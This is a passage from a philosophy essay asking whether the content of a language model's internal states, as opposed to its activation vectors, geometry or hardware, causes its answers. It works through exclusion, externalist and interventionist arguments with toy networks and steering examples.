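- in all relevantly similar situations where F is present, G is present;
- in all relevantly similar situations where F is absent, G is absent.

Suppose a drug cures patients at doses of 150 mg or more, and a patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking "more than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg doesn't cure anyone. Taking "exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because the patient would also have recovered on 200 mg. Taking "at least 150 mg" meets both conditions, so it made the difference.

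Suppose the earlier toy network answers whether Rome is in Italy, adding its first two activations to score "yes" and halving the third to score "no". A bilingual user gives it one of four statements.

| Vector | Statement | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 = (2, 1, 2) | Rome is in Italy | 3 | 1 | yes |
| v2 = (1, 3, 4) | Rome est en Italie | 4 | 2 | yes |
| v3 = (1, 0, 6) | Rome is in Spain | 1 | 3 | no |
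| v4 = (0, 2, 8) | Rome est en Espagne | 2 | 4 | no |

The user writes "Rome is in Italy", v1 occurs, and the answer is "yes". If she hadn't written the sentence in English, she would have written it in French, v2 would have occurred instead of v1, and the answer would still have been "yes". So having exactly v1 fails the second condition.

Carrying the content that Rome is in Italy meets both conditions, because the answer is "yes" with v1 or v2 and "no" with v3 or v4. The content, rather than the exact vector, made the difference, even though v1 and the weights were sufficient for the answer. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion because a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one.

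List and Menzies don't think this always happens. If v2 had led to "no", the content would have failed the first condition, and only the exact vector would have made the difference. A model that answers correctly in English and wrongly in French may be like that. In their view, whether exclusion runs up, runs down or doesn't apply depends on the system.

The result also depends on which vector would have occurred otherwise. Suppose the user had written "Rome is in Spain", and a researcher changed v3 into v1 by adding (1, 1, −4). Without the researcher's vector, v3 would have occurred and the answer would have been "no". In this case v1 and the content both meet the second condition, so both made a difference. Most steering experiments compare a steered run with an unsteered one, and that comparison alone does not favor content over the exact vector. To get downwards exclusion, a researcher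 would also have to vary the vector while keeping the content the same, for instance by rewording the prompt.

### Which coarser property?

The four vectors show that some property coarser than the exact vector made the difference. They don't show that it was content.

In the toy network, "yes" wins when the first two activations add up to more than half the third. The points where the two scores are equal form a plane, with v1 and v2 on one side and v3 and v4 on the other. Lying on the "yes" side, a purely geometric property that is coarser than any exact vector, therefore meets both of List and Menzies's conditions as well as the content does.

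The monkey experiment that List and Menzies discuss raises the same difficulty. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in monkeys that were about to reach for one of eight targets. A program predicted the target from average firing rates with 67.5 percent accuracy, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Different patterns of individual firing can produce the same average, so List and Menzies conclude that the intention, not the exact pattern, caused the reach. But the average firing rate, which is a property of neurons, is also the same across those patterns, so it may have made the difference just as much as the intention did.

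Two more vectors show that geometry and content can vary independently. Suppose a researcher replaces the network's state with (4, 0, 4), recorded from a sentence about cheese. The score for "yes" is 4 and the score for "no" is 2, so the network answers "yes" even though the state has no content about Rome. Now suppose the German sentence "Rom liegt in Italien" produces (1, 1, 6). The scores for "yes" and "no" are 2 and 3, so the network answers "no" even though the state carries the content that Rome is in Italy. In both cases the answer depends on which side of the plane the state is on, because the later layers compute with the numbers and the plane marks where their answer changes.

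Yablo considered a rival of this kind. The worry was that "syntactic" states, which are internal states described without their content, would screen off beliefs and desires. He replied that proportionality compares a cause only with its own parts and the wholes that contain it. Requiring a cause to beat every rival would be far too strict. He calculated that if each comparison were a coin toss, two candidates would eliminate each other 56 percent of the time, and with five candidates none would survive 98 percent of the time. His reply leaves content as a possible cause but doesn't show that it is a better candidate than the side of the plane.

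Yablo has another suggestion for that, using W. V. Quine's example of a cat that wants to get onto a roof. The bodily states that would count as wanting to get onto that roof vary so much that no manageable anatomical description could cover them. They have in common the goal of getting onto the roof. If the vectors that lead to "yes" were scattered all over activation space, content might likewise be the only thing they had in common.

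In the toy network, the vectors are not scattered, because one inequality describes them all. Truth directions weaken this reply for real models too, because they suggest that a model's states for true statements lie mostly on one side of a simple boundary. Researchers have less need to group the vectors by content when a simple geometric rule already groups them.

The reply is stronger when one content affects many answers. A state that represents Rome as being in Italy should also affect what the model says about the language on the station signs and the country's head of government. Each question may have its own boundary, and the set of vectors on the right side of all of them could be hard to describe except by what they represent. The exclusion argument doesn't show whether it is.

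### Does exclusion stop at the numbers?

So far, the numbers have corresponded to the neurons in Kim's argument. But a computer has a physical level below the numbers. A memory chip contains electric charges, which engineers treat as binary digits, and they treat groups of digits as numbers. The same activation vector can exist in a 16-bit or a 32-bit format, on chips from different manufacturers, or on paper if someone does the calculation by hand.

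Kim's premises therefore apply to vectors as well as to contents. Having a certain activation vector is not identical to having a certain pattern of charge, since other patterns could realize the same vector. The vector cannot change unless something physical changes. The charges in the machine are sufficient for the charges that follow and for whatever appears on the screen. The vector is not a second, independent cause of what appears there, so by the exclusion principle it caused nothing.

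The charges also settle details that the mathematics leaves open. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Chips that add in different orders can therefore produce slightly different probabilities from the same weights and activations. So closure holds strictly for the hardware but only approximately for the numbers.

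This is a version of a familiar complaint that Kim's argument proves too much. McDonnell notes that the same reasoning threatens blood type, air pressure and acidity, all of which depend on more basic physics. In 2003, Ned Block warned that if physics has no lowest level, causal powers will drain away without end. Holubenko defends Kim, arguing that none of Block's objections removes the contradictions Kim identified. Even if Holubenko is right, Kim's argument could still exclude vectors as causes along with contents.

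Someone might use List and Menzies's test to defend the claim that the vector caused the answer. If the chip had held the same vector in a different pattern of charge, the answer would have been the same, so the vector made the difference and the charges did not. This reasoning is fair, but one level up it favored content over v1, so anyone who uses it to defend the vector's causal role can't object to its use in defense of content.

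Kim would not use it in either case. List and Menzies quote his view that mental causation requires production, which is a stronger relation than dependence. They reply that he never explains what production is. If it only means that the cause is sufficient in many different circumstances, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not getting pregnant. Their complaint is reasonable, but even a good account of production would probably not make geometry a cause, since numbers don't push on anything the way charges in a chip push on each other.

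In *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), Kim answered the worry about generalization by distinguishing the relation between a whole and its parts, such as a table and its molecules, from the relation between two properties of the same thing, such as a person's pain and the brain state that realizes it. Kim holds that exclusion applies only to properties of the same thing. A ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its parts can do, so its mass doesn't compete with theirs, and causal powers aren't confined to the smallest particles.

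This is a good answer for tables. In a language model, it protects the causal role of the overall pattern of charge in a chip, which is a property of the whole chip and can do what no single charge can. But it doesn't protect the vector, because the vector and the pattern belong to the same machine, and the pattern realizes the vector just as a brain state realizes a pain. So by Kim's own distinction, exclusion threatens the vector.

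Kim tries to rescue such properties through what he calls functional reduction. He defines a property by its causal role, finds the physical state that plays that role, and counts having the property on that occasion as nothing more than being in that state. An activation vector is easy to reduce this way, because its role is to enter into certain additions and multiplications, and a pattern of charge plays that role. But the vector then has no causal powers beyond those of whichever charges realize it, so the same vector may have different powers on different chips.

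If content is also defined by its role within the network, the same procedure preserves its causal powers, with the same drawback. Representing that Rome is in Italy would mean being in a state that leads to "yes" when the question is about Italy, "Italian" when it is about the station signs, and so on, and some pattern of charge would play that role too. Exclusion would then give no reason to prefer geometry to content. The procedure fails only if content depends on something outside the network, such as how the model was trained or the city of Rome itself. No state of the chip can play a role partly defined by such things, so content would lose its causal powers even though the vector kept its own.

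## Can content cause anything if it is fixed by history, surroundings or effects?

Each step of a computation depends only on what is inside the system. Content that depends on things outside the system could therefore cause nothing, even if the numbers inside the system do have effects.

### Programs respond to form

Sorting software puts "Gift" after "Giant" and before "Glue" whether the word is English for a present or German for poison, because it compares only the codes of the letters. In a 1980 paper reprinted in *Mind Design*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor required theories of mind to treat mental processes the same way. Under his formality condition, mental processes have access only to the formal properties of mental representations. An operation is formal if we can specify it without mentioning truth, reference, meaning or any other semantic property. Fodor admitted that this was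 vague, and compared formal properties to the shapes of symbols.

Fodor's example was a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that stacked imaginary blocks and discussed its work in something like English. Winograd had arranged the program's memory as it would have been if the blocks were real, so all its beliefs, as Fodor put it, were false. The program ran just as it would have if they had been true.

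A transformer meets the formality condition too. Fodor counted rotating an image as a formal operation, although an image has no obvious syntax. Multiplying a vector by a matrix is formal in the same sense, since its instructions involve only positions and numbers.

Fodor still wanted psychologists to classify thoughts by content. He held that two thoughts could differ in content only if they also differed in form, so form could do the causing. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stephen Stich argued instead that if form does the causing, scientists can classify mental states by their form and causal relations, and leave content out. He called this the syntactic theory of mind. Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, describes Stich as giving content no role in theories of cognition, not even an explanatory one.

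Stich describes Mrs. T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss. When asked what happened to President McKinley, she answers that he was assassinated, but she can't say whether he is dead. Stich thought that our everyday talk of belief doesn't settle whether she still believes he was assassinated, whereas a syntactic theorist could record that the state behind her answer had survived but lost many of its connections. A similar case would be a model that, under steering, answers "True" to "Rome is in Spain" but still predicts Italian signs at Rome's station.

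### Same vectors, different contents

In 1975, Hilary Putnam described Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone could tell the two apart, an Earthman named Oscar and his double on Twin Earth both say "water quenches thirst". Oscar is talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ. Tyler Burge and others extended the point from words to thoughts. If they are right, two people can be alike on the inside and still think different things. Content that depends on surroundings or history in this way is called wide content. It breaks Fodor's link between content and form, because two thoughts can have the same form but different wide content.

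Language models could have twins too. Suppose that two towns are both called Milton, and that by coincidence their newspapers have printed identical text. Both papers report that the town's bridge opened in 1962, which is true in the first town, but the second town's bridge opened in 1963.

An engineer in each town trains a network on the local archive. Both use the same starting weights, order of texts and hardware, so the trained networks have identical weights. Someone in each town asks the local network, "Did the bridge open in 1962?" The two networks compute the same vectors and answer "yes" with the same probability. But their states arguably concern different bridges, and only the first network's state is true.

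A truth probe would give the same reading for both, and a steering vector would have the same effect on both. So even a perfect truth direction can only track something internal that usually goes with truth, and it can't separate truth from falsehood in every possible case.

Gaukroger's *Why broad content can't influence behaviour* examines the standard argument from cases like this. According to that argument, if varying a mental state's relations to the world never changes behavior while its intrinsic properties stay the same, those relations have no causal power over behavior.

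Fodor argued in 1987 that a fair test of whether twins behave differently puts both in the same surroundings. If the engineers exchanged their networks, the residents of each town would see the same words as before. By this test, the networks don't behave differently just because their outputs are about different bridges. Fodor also showed how easy it is to invent relational properties that have no effects. He called every particle in the universe an H-particle while his dime is heads up and a T-particle while it is tails up. Turning over the coin changes every H-particle into a T-particle without changing how any particle behaves.

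Fodor's remedy at the time was narrow content, which twins share and which determines a wide content when combined with their surroundings. Both networks might carry something like "the local bridge opened in 1962". That could help cause the answer, since it depends only on what is inside the network. But it isn't true or false until someone specifies which town is local, so it is only part of a content in the ordinary sense.

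### Content that depends on effects

A philosopher could avoid the problem of twins by defining a state's content by what the state does inside the system. Bernache Maldonado (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, contrasts this approach with input theories, in which a state's causes determine its content.

In Dretske's early input theory, a state's content is the information it carries because of its origin, whatever it later does. According to Fodor's later input theory, a symbol means "cow" because cows cause it, and because other things, such as a horse on a dark night, cause it only because cows do, while cows would cause it even if those other things didn't. In Ruth Millikan's theory, the best-known output theory, a honeybee's dance corresponds to many things but represents the location of nectar because other bees use it to fly there, and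 because that use helped their ancestors survive.

Output theories face a separate problem, illustrated by Molière's doctor, who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". To be dormitive is to have some property that puts people to sleep. Block's 2003 paper, *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, calls this sort of property second-order because it consists in having some other, first-order property with certain effects. In *Can the mind change the world?* (1990), Block argued that the first-order property, here the drug's chemistry, causes the sleep. Being dormitive makes no further causal contribution, since anything with the right chemistry is dormitive by definition.

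Block allowed an exception for a patient who reads on the label that a pill is dormitive and falls asleep purely from suggestion. The pill's being dormitive does matter in that case, but it matters because the patient knows about it, and a network's layers have no such knowledge of one another.

Suppose that representing Rome as being in Italy just means being in a state that produces "yes" to one question, "Italian" to another, and so on. Then "it answered 'yes' because it represented Rome as being in Italy" is no better than the doctor's explanation that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Kim's functional reduction would preserve the content's causal powers by identifying the content with whatever realizes it on each occasion. On Block's view, however, this makes the realizer's properties the cause, just as opium's chemistry causes sleep. Michael Rescorla's *The Causal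 Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012) answers Block with an interventionist theory of causal relevance.

*Explaining Content* (2024) applies the point to a belief that there is beer in the fridge. Functionalists partly explain that belief's content by the believer's disposition to go to the fridge for a beer, so they can't also explain the disposition by the content. The work raises the same objection to theories on which thinking DOG in front of dogs helps make a concept mean "dog".

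Bernache Maldonado raises the objection against output theories in general. If an internal state has content only once it is doing its job, its content can't be what gave it that job. The objection doesn't depend on content being abstract or indeterminate, so it would remain even if we settled exactly what the bee's dance means. Input theorists avoid this objection, but they have to explain, not just assert, how states with a certain content came to have effects that suit it.

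The objection also affects how researchers describe edits to models. Goldstein and Levinstein required a representation to help cause behavior, and counted successful edits as evidence that a model's states meet this requirement. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) connects a state's content to its causal role, which includes both its causes and its effects. If an edit's effect on the answer is part of what makes a state a representation of Rome, nobody can explain that effect by saying that the state represents Rome.

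We could partly avoid this problem by letting a state's effects determine whether it represents anything and its causes determine what it represents. Dretske's early theory worked roughly this way. It counted a state as a belief only if the state helped control output, but the state's origin alone determined its content. A state's effects would then not be part of what makes it about Rome rather than Paris.

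*How Does Mind Matter?* considers resemblance instead. The height of a column of mercury rises and falls with the temperature, and it is also a physical property with effects of its own. If representation worked like this, the structure that makes a state a representation could also make it a cause. But anything in the first Milton network that resembles the history of the first bridge, as reported in its newspaper, resembles the story in the second newspaper just as well. So resemblance may explain why the internal structure matters, but it can't explain why it should matter which bridge the structure is about.

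Millikan could instead say that past effects fix the content and present effects follow from it. Today's dance represents nectar because of what earlier dances did, so it would represent nectar even if no bee responded to it. This avoids defining a state by the effect it has to explain, but it makes content depend on history again, so the problem of the twins returns.

### Dretske on wiring

A vending machine releases a chocolate bar because of the size and weight of the coin, and a perfect counterfeit works just as well. But the coin's value still explains why engineers built the machine to respond to objects of that size and weight.

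In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske treated content as a structuring cause of behavior rather than a triggering cause. When someone presses a switch and a light comes on, the press is the triggering cause, which explains why the light came on just then. The electrician's earlier wiring is a structuring cause, which explains why pressing that switch turns on the light rather than ringing the doorbell.

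One of Dretske's examples was a bird that learns to avoid monarch butterflies, which are poisonous:

1. A young jay already has some internal state, C, that occurs when it sees a monarch. C indicates monarchs.
2. The jay eats one and is sick. Learning then connects C to turning away. It connects C, rather than some other state, because C is the one that occurs when monarchs are around.
3. C now has the job of indicating monarchs. If a viceroy, a similar butterfly, sets it off, C misrepresents the viceroy as a monarch.
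4. The jay turns away from the viceroy. Light from the viceroy triggered C, but C makes the jay turn away because C indicated monarchs when the jay was learning.

So the content, or at least the indicating from which it grew, explains the connection between C and the movement. It doesn't trigger anything.

Critics replied that this places the cause in the past. The earlier occurrences of C that indicated monarchs are over, and the connection in the jay's brain now is enough to make it turn away. A replica that came into existence by chance a moment ago would turn away too. That is true, but it doesn't show that the indicating was irrelevant to why the real jay turns away. Two people can have identical scars, one from a knife and one from a dog, and the dog still caused the second scar.

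Dretske's defenders can say the same about the Milton networks. The first newspaper printed "1962" because the bridge opened that year, and the second printed it through carelessness. Each history caused its network's weights, even though the weights turned out the same. The twin argument is strong against the idea that wide content has an additional effect on each answer, but much weaker against the idea that it helped shape the network that produces the answers.

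The drawback is that content acts only in the past. If someone asks the first network about the bridge a thousand times, the bridge's history explains why the network responds to such questions as it does, but adds nothing new to the thousandth answer.

### Gradient descent as wiring

Dretske distinguished devices that learn from devices that people design. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools, and it switches on the furnace because an engineer who knew what the bending indicated wired it to do so. Dretske thought that the indication itself, rather than a designer's knowledge of it, explains the wiring only in devices that learn.

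Language models are shaped mostly by learning. In gradient descent, an algorithm compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the text, then adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable, without anyone deciding which activation should affect which word.

Here is a small case. A network has two activations, a and b, and multiplies each by a weight. The total is its score for "yes", and a total of zero means a probability of 50 percent. Activation a is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while b is 1 for any statement in English. Both weights start at zero. After each example, the algorithm changes each weight by

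(target − probability of "yes") × activation

where the target is 1 if the text continues with "yes" and 0 if it continues with "no".

| Statement | a | b | Text continues | Probability of "yes" | New weight on a | New weight on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy | 1 | 1 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rome is in Spain | −1 | 1 | no | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

After two examples, a controls the answer and b has no effect on it. The algorithm strengthened the connection from a because a varied with the correct answer. It undid its change to the connection from b because b did not vary with the correct answer.

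Steering the network by adding 2 to a while it processes "Rome is in Spain" raises the probability of "yes" from 27 to 73 percent, but adding 2 to b does not change it. The edit to a works because of what a indicated during training. If a had stayed at 1 for both statements, as b did, both weights would have ended at about −0.23, and the same edit would have lowered the probability of "yes" from 39 to 28 percent. A test of Dretske's claim on a real model would therefore change the model's training data as well as its activations.

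Language models don't fit Dretske's account exactly, because their indicators develop together with the use the network makes of them. In his example, the jay could already tell monarchs from other things before it learned to avoid them, so learning recruited an existing indicator. A language model starts with random weights, and early in training no activation indicates much about truth. Gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce an activation at the same time as the weights that use it. If an activation correlates weakly with the right answer, training makes the later layers rely on it a little more, and that reliance leads gradient descent to strengthen the correlation.

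It is also unclear what the activation indicated. The algorithm in the example compared predictions with text and never checked where Rome is, so the activation a would have gained the same weight if it had varied with what people write, true or not. Marks and Tegmark couldn't separate truth from common belief with their simple statements. On Dretske's account, which of the two the activation represents depends on the training history. If people write what is true because it is true, truth is also a structuring cause, though a more remote one. But when people repeat a misconception, training favors whatever predicts the misconception.

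The small transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues trained suits Dretske's account better than most models do. They created its training data, so they knew what shaped its weights. This is harder to trace in a large commercial model. But when developers reward a model for mathematical answers that a program has verified as correct, correctness itself affects the weights, and a state that developed this way would more plausibly indicate truth.

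### What an injected vector inherits

An experimenter who steers a model replaces the usual trigger with her own and leaves the wiring as training set it. Neuroscientists do much the same when they use light to activate particular neurons in an animal. In *Beyond Mechanism*, Potter and Mitchell (2025) argue that a full explanation of the animal's behavior must include why activating those neurons has that effect, even though this kind of control makes it tempting to treat the neurons as the whole cause. One of the tools they recommend for explaining this is the distinction between triggering and structuring causes.

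A separate question is whether the steered state has the same content as the states it imitates. A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast still signals a fire, though wrongly, because its function is to signal fires whatever sets it off. By the same reasoning, if a network is processing a false statement and an experimenter puts it into the state that normally goes with true ones, the network represents the false statement as true.

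The answer is the same on Fodor's later theory. The experimenter built her vector from the model's activations on true statements. She could not have built it without those activations, but they would have occurred even if she had never intervened. So steering, the unusual cause of the state, depends on the usual cause and not the reverse, as with the horse on a dark night.

All this assumes that steering puts the network into the same kind of state as ordinary text does. In the earlier invented example, adding the difference of means to a false statement's activations gave exactly those of a true one. Real edits are rarely so exact. Li and colleagues shifted the activations of their chosen heads by 15 standard deviations, probably well beyond where ordinary text puts them. Training can't have selected the network's response to states that never occurred. The network still computes an output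 from such a state, but that output may not show how it uses the states that ordinary text produces.

There is no sharp point at which stronger steering turns a state with content into one without it. The difficulty is worse if, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argued, very different vectors can have the same effect on the answer. If only one of two such vectors produced a state like those that arise normally, only that vector would give the network a state with the content, but both would change the answer.

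### Which function does a gate compute?

Some philosophers infer from the insensitivity of computations to content that content is causally irrelevant. Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, call this the sensitivity argument. They accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows. Their case rests on computational indeterminacy, the fact that one physical state can realize several formal structures.

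Shagrir's earlier example of an electronic gate shows how this works. The gate has two inputs and one output. A voltage counts as low if it is under 2.5 volts, medium between 2.5 and 5, and high above 5. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To treat the gate as a logical device, someone has to decide which voltages count as 1.

| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If medium and high count as 1 |
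|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With the first grouping, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. With the second, the voltages are the same but the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR.

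Even when the grouping is fixed, the interpretation can vary. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, separate these two problems and illustrate the second with a slide rule. A slide rule physically adds two lengths, but users read the result as a product because the scale is logarithmic.

In *The role of the environment in computational explanations* (2019), Harbecke and Shagrir argued that a system's internal mechanism isn't enough to determine what it computes, and that context is also needed. Shagrir holds that content selects which computation the system performs. He imagines two physically identical brain parts, one that computes depth in a visual system and one that computes a property of sounds in a distant creature's auditory system. In his view, they perform different computations because different formal structures underlie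 the two tasks.

This gives content a way to matter even though no step of the computation responds to it. As a rough comparison, no step of a washing machine's wool program detects wool, yet the wool in the drum explains why that program is running. So it doesn't follow that content is irrelevant just because the computation doesn't respond to it, and Harbecke and Shagrir are right to reject that inference.

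Wool in the drum leads someone to turn the dial, which changes how the washing machine behaves. It is harder to see how content could affect the gate in this way, because nothing changes a setting on the gate. It realizes both AND and OR all the time, and choosing one of them as "the" computation doesn't change any of its voltages.

The output could drive a motor that moves an arm. If the motor starts only above 5 volts, the arm moves only when both inputs are high, and AND explains its behavior. If the motor starts at 2.5 volts, the arm moves unless both inputs are low, and OR explains it. The motor's starting voltage determines which explanation applies, and a technician can measure that voltage without considering what anything represents.

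Frances Egan makes this objection to a similar case. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes two ways to connect the same gate to an arm and pressure sensors. In one, high voltages represent pressure on the left or right side of the gripping surface, and OR explains the arm's movement. In the other, low voltages represent pressure, and AND explains it. Egan, who regards content as a gloss on the real explanation, replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the deciding facts are about what the voltages cause, not what they represent. She thinks content adds nothing to the explanation once we know how the device responds to each voltage.

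Shagrir could reply that the content consists in causal facts of this kind. A high voltage represents pressure on the left because a sensor on the left produces it. But then content gets its causal role from the sensor, as an input theorist would already have said, and the indeterminacy adds little.

According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins*, what a state represents depends on which algorithm it helps to implement. This becomes circular if the algorithm also depends on what the states represent. Anyone who holds both claims needs some further fact to start from, and the obvious candidates are the causal connections and history that Egan thinks are sufficient.

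A language model is less indeterminate than the gate at one level, because its engineers have already decided which patterns of charge count as which numbers. But the same question arises when researchers group those numbers into larger variables. One researcher might treat a range of activations as "the statement is true", and another might treat an overlapping range as "most people would agree". For statements where truth and common belief coincide, both descriptions could fit every answer the model gives. If content determines which description is right, it determines which function the model computes, but the probabilities the model assigns to its answers are the same under either description.

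## Does adding a vector count as an intervention on content?

A researcher can find out whether a pill helps people sleep by giving it to some people and not to others, then comparing how long they sleep. She doesn't need to trace the steps between the pill and the sleep. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation, called interventionism, on experiments like this. According to the theory, X causes Y if some change to X, made in the right way, would change Y.

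Steering looks like the same kind of experiment, with the content of a model's state in place of the pill. Some work on neural networks already relies on the theory. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins*, for instance, treats computational explanations as causal explanations, which describe what would have happened if things had been different. But adding a steering vector changes numbers, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a proper way to change content.

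### Woodward's conditions

Woodward counts a change to X as an intervention, for the purpose of finding out whether X causes Y, only if it meets four conditions. Weslake gives a version of them that comes to roughly this, where I is whatever the experimenter uses to change X:

1. I is a cause of X.
2. At least one setting of I is enough, in the circumstances, to settle the value of X.
3. I affects Y, if at all, only through X.
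4. I is statistically independent of any causes of Y that don't work through X.

Suppose the researcher tosses a coin for each volunteer and gives the pill to those who get heads. The toss causes people to take the pill, and heads guarantees that they do. If those people also got quieter rooms, the toss would affect their sleep by a route other than the pill, which would break the third condition. If she instead gave the pill to the youngest volunteers, she would break the fourth, since young people may sleep longer anyway.

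On Woodward's account, X can cause Y even if some changes to X don't change Y. Turning an oven from 200 to 201 degrees may do nothing to a cake, but the oven's temperature still affects it.

Adding a vector is an excellent intervention on the activations themselves, closer to the ideal than most drug trials. Suppose a researcher sets the steering strength to 0 or 3 at one layer and position. Her choice changes the activations there and, for a given prompt, determines them exactly. It affects the model's answer only through those activations, because the later layers receive no other trace of it. She can also run every prompt at both strengths, which makes her choice independent of the prompt.

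After steering, V still depends partly on the prompt. Replacing the activations outright, as Marks and Tegmark did to find where to steer, removes that dependence. Weslake calls the first kind of intervention soft and the second hard, and reports that Woodward accepts both.

### Adding content to the model

So V causes B. To ask about content, we need a third variable, C, for whether the model's state carries the content that Rome is in Italy.

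The toy network from earlier sections outputs "no" for "Rome is in Spain". Adding (1, 1, −4) to that sentence's vector gives (2, 1, 2), the vector for "Rome is in Italy", and the output becomes "yes".

A diagram of this would have an arrow from the researcher's choice to V and another from V to B. V guarantees C, at least if the network's weights, history and surroundings stay the same, just as having four coins guarantees having an even number. But V doesn't cause C, so the link between them is not an arrow. The dispute is about whether to add an arrow from C to B.

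The argument that the content caused the answer is that the researcher changed what the state represents, and the answer changed. If she had left the content alone, the answer would have stayed "no". Michael Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, describes an "interventionist turn" in which many philosophers argued that Woodward's theory lets us establish mental causation by experiment.

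Some properties of the state, such as whether the sentence is in English or French, would fail this test. Translating "Rome is in Italy" into French changes the vector to (1, 3, 4), but the answer is still "yes".

### Baumgartner's objection

Baumgartner argued in 2009 and 2010 that Woodward's own conditions rule this reasoning out. Applied to steering, his argument runs as follows:

1. C causes B only if there is a possible intervention on C that would change B.
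2. An intervention on C must affect B only through C.
3. V guarantees C, so nobody can change C without changing V.
4. V affects B.
5. Anything that changes C therefore also reaches B through V, by a route that doesn't include C.
6. So there are no interventions on C with respect to B, and C doesn't cause B.

On this view, adding the vector is like making the room quieter. The researcher wanted to test the effect of content but changed something else that also affects the result. Unlike with the room, no better experiment could separate the two.

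Unlike Kim's exclusion argument, Baumgartner's doesn't need the premise that the physical state is sufficient for the effect. It would work even if the activations were only part of the cause of the answer and the rest lay outside the network.

Like Kim's argument, the objection would rule out too much. The charges in a chip guarantee the vector, so by the same six steps, adding a vector wouldn't be an intervention on V either, and the nearly ideal experiment would show nothing about vectors.

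Woodward makes a similar point with cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. Nobody can change a patient's LDL while keeping both her HDL and her total the same, but that is no reason to doubt that LDL clogs arteries. Weslake generalizes this by noting that for any variable, someone can define others that are logically tied to it. If experimenters had to hold all of those constant, no variable would count as a cause.

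### Leaving the vector out

Woodward's reply, which he developed in 2015, is that variables belong in the same causal model only if it is possible to set each of them independently of the others. A causal model, in this sense, is a set of variables with equations for how each would respond to changes in the others. Weslake builds the requirement into the definition of an intervention. He keeps the first two conditions and replaces the others with these:

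- In every model that contains I, X and Y, every path from I to Y goes through X.
- In every such model, I is statistically independent of the causes of Y that lie on paths without X.

Nobody can set the toy network's vector to (2, 1, 2) without giving its state the content that Rome is in Italy. V and C therefore can't appear in the same causal model, and the route through V no longer disqualifies the experiment. Adding (1, 1, −4) now counts as an intervention on C, and since it changes the answer, C causes B.

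The amendment reflects a disagreement about what a cause has to do, though it may look like a rule invented to get the desired result. Baumgartner's argument requires C to make a difference to B while every other cause of B is held fixed. Under the amended conditions, only the causes that could stay the same while C changed have to be held fixed.

Weslake supports the weaker requirement with an argument from Elliott Sober about probabilities. To find out what C adds to V, we would compare the probability of "yes" given V and C with its probability given V without C:

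P(yes | V = (2, 1, 2), not C) = P(yes, V = (2, 1, 2), not C) / P(V = (2, 1, 2), not C)

The vector guarantees the content, so the denominator is 0 and the probability is undefined. The calculation therefore doesn't test whether content has an effect. Weslake also points out that scientists who test whether a higher-level property has an effect don't try to hold constant the lower-level facts that guarantee that property.

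The amended conditions help people who think that the physical facts guarantee the mental ones, but they don't help dualists. Suppose content were something extra that accompanied certain vectors only because of a law of nature, as some dualists think feelings accompany brain states. It would then be possible in principle to have the vector without the content, so V and C could appear in the same causal model. The researcher would have to hold V constant while varying C, and the answer would never change, so content would have no effects.

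In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) develop what they consider the strongest interventionist version of the exclusion argument so far, then propose a new way to overcome it in principle. The probabilistic supervenience in their title would mean that a physical state makes a mental state likely without guaranteeing it. It's hard to see how this would give content a causal role in a transformer. If C could vary while V stayed constant, a researcher would have to check whether varying C changed the model's answers, but the activations and weights already fix the probability of every answer.

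In 2018 Baumgartner argued that evidence can't settle whether mental causation exists. Suppose Ada believes that content causes the model's answer, while Ben believes that the vector causes it and content only accompanies the vector. Any experiment that changes the content also changes the vector, so Ada and Ben always expect the same result. If the amended theory is correct, Ada is right, but because of how the theory defines a cause, not because of any steering result.

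### What still has to stay constant

The researcher may ignore V because V guarantees C. She may not ignore anything that can vary independently of C.

Changing "Rome is in Italy" to "Rome est en Espagne" changes both the language and the answer. This isn't an intervention on the language, because the content changed too, and content and language can vary separately. To intervene on one, an experimenter has to keep the other the same.

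The same rule is a problem for content because of the rival geometric property from the discussion of exclusion. Let G be whether the first two activations add up to more than half the third, which determines the toy network's answer. G and C can vary independently, since the cheese sentence, (4, 0, 4), got a "yes" without any content about Rome, and the German sentence got a "no" although it had the right content.

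So G and C can appear in the same model, and adding (1, 1, −4) to "Rome is in Spain" changed both. The change reached the answer through G, by a path that doesn't include C, which the amended conditions forbid. To intervene on C properly, the researcher has to keep G the same, for example by changing (2, 1, 2) to (4, 0, 4), which removes the content about Rome and leaves the answer as "yes".

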